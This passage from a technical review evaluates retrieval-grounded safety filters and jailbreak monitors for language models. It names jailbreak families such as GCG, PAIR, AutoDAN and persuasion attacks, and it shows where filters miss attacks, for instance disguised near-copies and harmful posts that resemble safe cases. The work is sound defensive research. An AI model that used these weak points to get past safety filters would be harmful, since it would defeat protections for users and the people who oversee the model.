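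For such attacks, Piet and colleagues propose a monitor that tests a prompt's effect on a model. If the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It raises an alarm if the new answers cover at least five types of harm. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, with false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. Because it starts only after the model has given a harmful answer, it is better suited to finding new entries for a library than to blocking the first attack.

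The dataset covers only single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests, and the researchers assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector. Performance could decline much faster if attackers do. Sangfor's record also suggests a faster pace, since 15 threats required updates in about two months, though its staff were actively looking for them.

### Retrieval on advertising and social media platforms

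In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe how Google has used a language model to classify ads with the help of retrieved examples and added reasoning. They report that it can enforce a new violation pattern in "O(1) days", which probably means a few days, although the notation literally means only that the time has a fixed upper limit. In the abstract, they claim better memorization and generalization than other models, but give no detection rate, false refusal rate or library size.

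*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a filter from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. CaseLaw compares a post with up to 40,000 labeled past cases and takes a vote among the labels of the nearest 16. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts only if the post meets that threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. The main tests use posts that may stir up hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk.

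These tests include a direct measure of a stale library. The researchers added exemptions to the policy that changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. For a language model that read examples from an unrevised library, average recall across the four risk levels fell from 65% to 54%. For CaseLaw, the researchers corrected the labels of affected cases, and recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. The two filters also differ in design, and Lu and colleagues don't report how CaseLaw would have done with its old labels.

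Separate tests show why adding live cases doesn't always help. The scores below are the plain average of F1 over the four risk levels.

| Cases in the library | Composition | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Balanced, no near-duplicates | 64.0 |
| 5,000 | Balanced, no near-duplicates | 72.3 |
| 40,000 | Balanced, no near-duplicates | 83.8 |
| 40,000 | Balanced, 75% in groups of near-duplicates | 69.5 |
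| 40,000 | Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |

The library with 40,000 cases and many near-duplicates does worse than one with 5,000 distinct cases. Near-duplicates waste space and can also fill most of the 16 places in the vote, leaving few for other cases. Live traffic is often repetitive and dominated by a few common labels, so the steady gains from growing *GuardrailAgent*'s library may not continue in a system that stores whatever its users send.

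To guard against bad labels, Xiaohongshu holds new cases in a temporary store while moderators check a sample from each batch. A batch may enter the library only if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. Even so, if every batch had 5% wrong labels, a library of 40,000 cases would contain 2,000 errors. Posts sent for human review could supply reliable labels for topics that the library doesn't cover. But a harmful post that closely matches several safe cases would not reach a reviewer, because the vote would approve it.

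### What company reports leave out

None of these companies reports how many harmful messages got through in live use before and after an update, or how long attacks went unnoticed. They also don't report how many benign messages their filters blocked each day, so readers can't tell how much an update disrupted ordinary users. Sangfor gives no results for nine of its 15 threats, including the one its automated process failed to close.

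Companies also rarely report how often their libraries lack a useful precedent. Lu and colleagues define a measure for this, the share of posts that CaseLaw decides without a human reviewer, but give no value. Their main test counts every referral as a missed case, and recall was at least 76% at every risk level under the original policy, so CaseLaw referred at most 24% of the test posts. The test posts came from the same collection as the library, so the share referred could be much higher when users start posting about something new.

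## How overlap between library and test set distorts the results

When the library and the test prompts come from the same collection, a filter can look more general than it is. If the library contains a near-copy of a test prompt, the filter only has to match the two, a problem researchers call leakage. The score then measures how well the filter detects prompts that resemble library entries, even if the researchers meant to measure how well it detects new ones.

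### How near-copies get into a test

Suppose researchers write four paraphrases of each of 100 harmful prompts, shuffle all 500 texts, put 80% of them in the library and use the rest as the test set. The chance that a test prompt has no other version in the library is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, because all four other versions would have to be in the test set too. The filter in the earlier coverage example would detect about 95% of the harmful prompts in this test, compared with 67.5% in live use at 50% coverage.

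Splitting the data by harmful request keeps versions of the same request from appearing in both the library and the test set, but the two can still share templates. Choi and colleagues split HarmBench this way for MEMBRANE, but the ReNeLLM attack has only three templates: completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text. A new request in the test set therefore usually comes in a template the library already contains. PAP draws on 40 persuasion techniques, so its test prompts are less likely to have close matches in the library. With both attacks in the library, the filter caught 99.7% of ReNeLLM prompts and 77.7% of PAP prompts. The gap may simply mean that persuasion is harder to detect, but the ReNeLLM score is still weak evidence that the filter would catch new templates.

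Overlap can also make false refusals look rarer. The same language model wrote the benign counterparts for HarmBench in both the library and the test, so the two sets may share phrasing. This could partly explain why MEMBRANE refused fewer of the test counterparts than of XSTest's harmless prompts, which other researchers wrote. But XSTest's prompts also look more dangerous, which could account for some of the difference.

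Simple duplicate checks catch only some of the overlap. Ronchetti dropped any Aegis 2.0 test prompt that matched a library entry exactly or shared its first 200 characters. This removes jailbreaks that open with the same script, but it misses a copy with one word changed near the start. Choi and colleagues reject a new entry if its cosine distance to an existing one is below 0.15. Their check keeps near-duplicates out of the library but doesn't compare the library with the test set.

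A check for exact copies could miss much of the overlap between library and test set, as an experiment in *GuardrailAgent* suggests. The developers took 1,440 jailbreaks and replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer matched the stored prompts. After all the rounds, 1,208 of the jailbreaks still matched. This robustness is useful in a filter, but it also means that a test set could share no exact text with the library and still consist mostly of prompts the library covers.

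### Paraphrases on one side of the split

In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) prevented paraphrase leakage by splitting the original prompts first and keeping every paraphrase on the same side as its original. With this split, they tested two ordinary retrieval pipelines for content moderation, one using commercial embeddings and a hosted language model, the other using open-source search and a local Llama 3. Each caught only 44% of unsafe content.

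Their own filter, RAG-Safe, adds training examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, retrieves a more varied set of examples and uses a decision rule that favors catching unsafe content. It caught about 56% of unsafe prompts. Accuracy stayed at about 0.66, so the filter must have wrongly flagged about one more safe prompt for each additional unsafe one it caught. If half the test prompts were unsafe, for example, false refusals would have risen from 12% to 24%. The gain may therefore come mostly from a stricter threshold. Salinas-Medina and Liu found similar behavior in a classifier without retrieval.

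The paper describes its testbed as compact, and small tests have wide margins of error. With 50 unsafe prompts, for instance, the two detection rates would correspond to 22 and 28 catches, a difference that could easily be chance. The 44% rate also doesn't show how much leakage would have raised the score, because the content may simply be hard to detect. Measuring the effect of leakage would require running the same pipeline on a split made without regard to paraphrases.

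### Public prompts and newly written ones

Leakage can also come from the filter's language model, which may recognize test prompts without any library if its training data included the benchmark. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. All ten are fine-tuned models that don't search a library, so the results apply only to what the language model might contribute to a retrieval-grounded filter.

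Accuracy was lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. But 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

We can estimate the share of harmful prompts each model caught from the published scores. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The same calculation gives these ranges for three other models.

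| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection, public prompts | Detection, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The first three models detect far fewer of the new attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B detects old and new attacks at about the same rate, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the smaller share of benign prompts.

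Young suspects that the models were trained on the public benchmarks but says this can't be proved. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. About half present a harmful request as research or corporate work. In one, the user poses as a vendor's employee and asks how to access a company's vendor database, whereas a typical public prompt is an open request for a script to hijack someone's computer. Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail may be right to allow it. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts in the same styles as the public ones, with the same share of benign prompts.

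The MEMBRANE experiments compare a retrieval-grounded filter's score with its score when the library is empty. This partly corrects for what the reading model had already learned about a benchmark. But if the model had memorized many test prompts, the comparison would understate the library's value, because the filter would catch more of the attacks without it.

### GuardrailAgent's library and its test sets

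GuardrailAgent's stored prompts come from three public datasets: JailbreakBench, ToxicChat and DoAnythingNow, a collection of jailbreaks from online communities. Its developers took the test attacks from two others, JailbreakRadar and WildJailbreak, but many of these attacks also appear among the stored prompts. The detection rates below are for ChatGLM3-6B and include attacks caught in the reply.

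| Test attack | Related content in the library | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIM and DevMode | Community jailbreaks from the research that the developers cite for both scripts | 100% for each |
| GCG | GCG prompts and a summary of the GCG paper | 93.8% |
| PAIR | PAIR prompts and a summary of the PAIR paper | 75.6% |
| AutoDAN | A summary of the AutoDAN paper | 100% |
| TAP | A summary of the TAP paper | 78.1% |
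| Base64 combined with other tricks | A summary of the paper that the developers cite for the combination | 99.4% |
| GPTFuzz | Nothing listed under that name | 100% |
| WildJailbreak prompts | Community jailbreaks from other collections | 87.5% |

AIM and DevMode are the most likely near-copies, because both are fixed scripts that the library may already contain. *GuardrailAgent* does not describe any step that removes such matches.

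However, a shared attack name doesn't guarantee similar text. The library contains both prompts and a paper summary for PAIR, but PAIR has the lowest detection rate in the table because its prompts vary so much. The library has neither for GPTFuzz, yet the filter caught every GPTFuzz prompt, perhaps because the templates resemble community scripts. The developers would need to compare the texts to measure the overlap.

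Some datasets also supply the library in one study and the test in another. WildJailbreak, for example, provides 50,000 library entries for Safety Context Retrieval and test prompts for GuardrailAgent. JailbreakBench is part of GuardrailAgent's library and of Young's public test set. An operator who merged several published libraries would therefore be unable to use some standard benchmarks to test a filter on unfamiliar attacks.

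### How the main studies built their tests

| Study | Source of the library | Source of the test | Tested attack strategy in the library? | False refusals measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues | CoPro, with matching entries from I2P++ and UD in one version | CoPro, I2P++ and UD | No jailbreaks tested | Only as part of AUPRC |
| kNNGuard on harmful content, Ronchetti | Aegis 2.0 | Other prompts from Aegis 2.0 | Not separated by strategy | Only as part of AUROC |
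| RAG-Safe, Salinas-Medina and Liu | Part of one testbed | Other originals and their paraphrases | Not separated by strategy | Only as part of accuracy and F1 |
| MEMBRANE, main test, Choi and colleagues | HarmBench or AgentHarm | Other requests from the same benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| MEMBRANE, withheld attacks, Choi and colleagues | The same, with five attacks | The same, with the sixth attack | No, unless attacks share strategies | Yes |
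| Safety Context Retrieval, new attacks, Chen and colleagues | WildJailbreak and 100 examples of the tested attack | 100 other examples of that attack | Yes | No |
| Safety Context Retrieval, common attacks, Chen and colleagues | WildJailbreak's plain harmful requests | HarmBench requests with GCG, PAIR, TAP or an attack that adds harmful examples | No | No |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Three public datasets and 30 paper summaries | JailbreakRadar and WildJailbreak | Mostly yes | Yes, on 1,000 chatbot-written prompts |

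None of these tests combines a library from an outside source, an attack strategy missing from that library and a measured false refusal rate. MEMBRANE's withheld-attack test lacks only the outside source. Safety Context Retrieval's common-attack test uses a library from an outside source but doesn't measure false refusals.

In that common-attack test, Chen and colleagues reduced the average success rate of GCG attacks from 34.9% to 2.5%, although the library held no GCG prompts. A fixed set of examples had already reduced it to 9.9%. GCG also leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a stored request on the same topic can still be a close match. The result is therefore better evidence that the library covers the topics of these requests than that the filter generalizes to new attack strategies.

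### A test that isolates coverage

An operator can apply the comparison suggested earlier for fraud entries to one attack strategy at a time. In an invented example, a library has 1,000 entries, and 120 of them involve persuasion. The operator first groups prompts that share an original, a template or a source, then puts each whole group in either the library or the test set. To withhold persuasion, the operator removes every entry that involves it, whatever attack method produced the entry, including PAIR prompts that rely on persuasion and summaries of papers about it.

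The test set has 400 persuasion attacks and 2,000 benign prompts, some of which use persuasive language. The operator compares four libraries, setting the threshold for each so that the filter blocks 2% of a separate set of benign prompts.

| Library | Entries | Detection of persuasion attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 82% |
| 120 random entries removed | 880 | 80% |
| All persuasion entries removed | 880 | 56% |
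| Empty | 0 | 45% |

Removing the persuasion entries lowers the filter's score by 26 points. About 2 of those points come from the library being smaller, and the other 24 from the missing strategy. The operator should repeat the random removal several times, because a difference of 2 points on 400 attacks could be due to chance.

The remaining entries add 11 points to the empty library's score, or 30% of the 37 points that the full library adds. Dividing the score with the remaining entries (56) by the full library's score (82) would give 68%, the same kind of overstatement as in MEMBRANE's transfer results.

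The false refusal rate has to stay fixed because removing entries can change how strict the filter is. Suppose the library without persuasion entries, used with the full library's threshold, caught 74% of attacks but blocked 6% of benign prompts. Detection would then appear to fall by 8 points instead of 26. If the reading model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can apply a threshold to the probability it gives to "unsafe", which is the score Class-RAG uses.

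The operator then sorts the 400 attacks by their distance to the nearest entry in the library without persuasion.

| Cosine distance to the nearest entry | Attacks | Detection with this library | Detection with an empty library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 40 | 95% | 55% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 120 | 75% | 45% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 160 | 45% | 45% |
| Above 0.45 | 80 | 30% | 40% |

The library improves detection only for attacks at a distance of less than 0.30 from an entry. It makes no difference for the next-closest group and lowers detection of the most distant attacks, as irrelevant entries did in Class-RAG. The 40 closest attacks may be near-copies that the earlier grouping missed. Excluding them reduces the library's gain over an empty library from 11 points to about 8.

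Ronchetti's results offer some support for reporting detection by distance. With Qwen3.5-4B on HaluBench, the average distance from an input to its 13 nearest entries rose from 0.706 to 0.869 as inputs got longer, while AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.598. The inputs' length and subject matter also changed, so distance may not be the only cause.

The same figures show why an operator can't use one set of distance bands for every filter. In kNNGuard's activations, an average distance of 0.706 was close enough for almost perfect detection, but with many sentence encoders the same distance would indicate unrelated texts. The operator could instead divide the attacks into four equal groups, from nearest to farthest. Measuring distance with a second encoder also helps, since the filter's own encoder may place a disguised copy far from its original.

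When the operator withholds a harm category such as fraud, the remaining entries must still cover the attack strategies that the fraud entries used. If only the fraud entries contained role play, withholding them would also remove that strategy, and the operator couldn't tell which gap caused the missed attacks.
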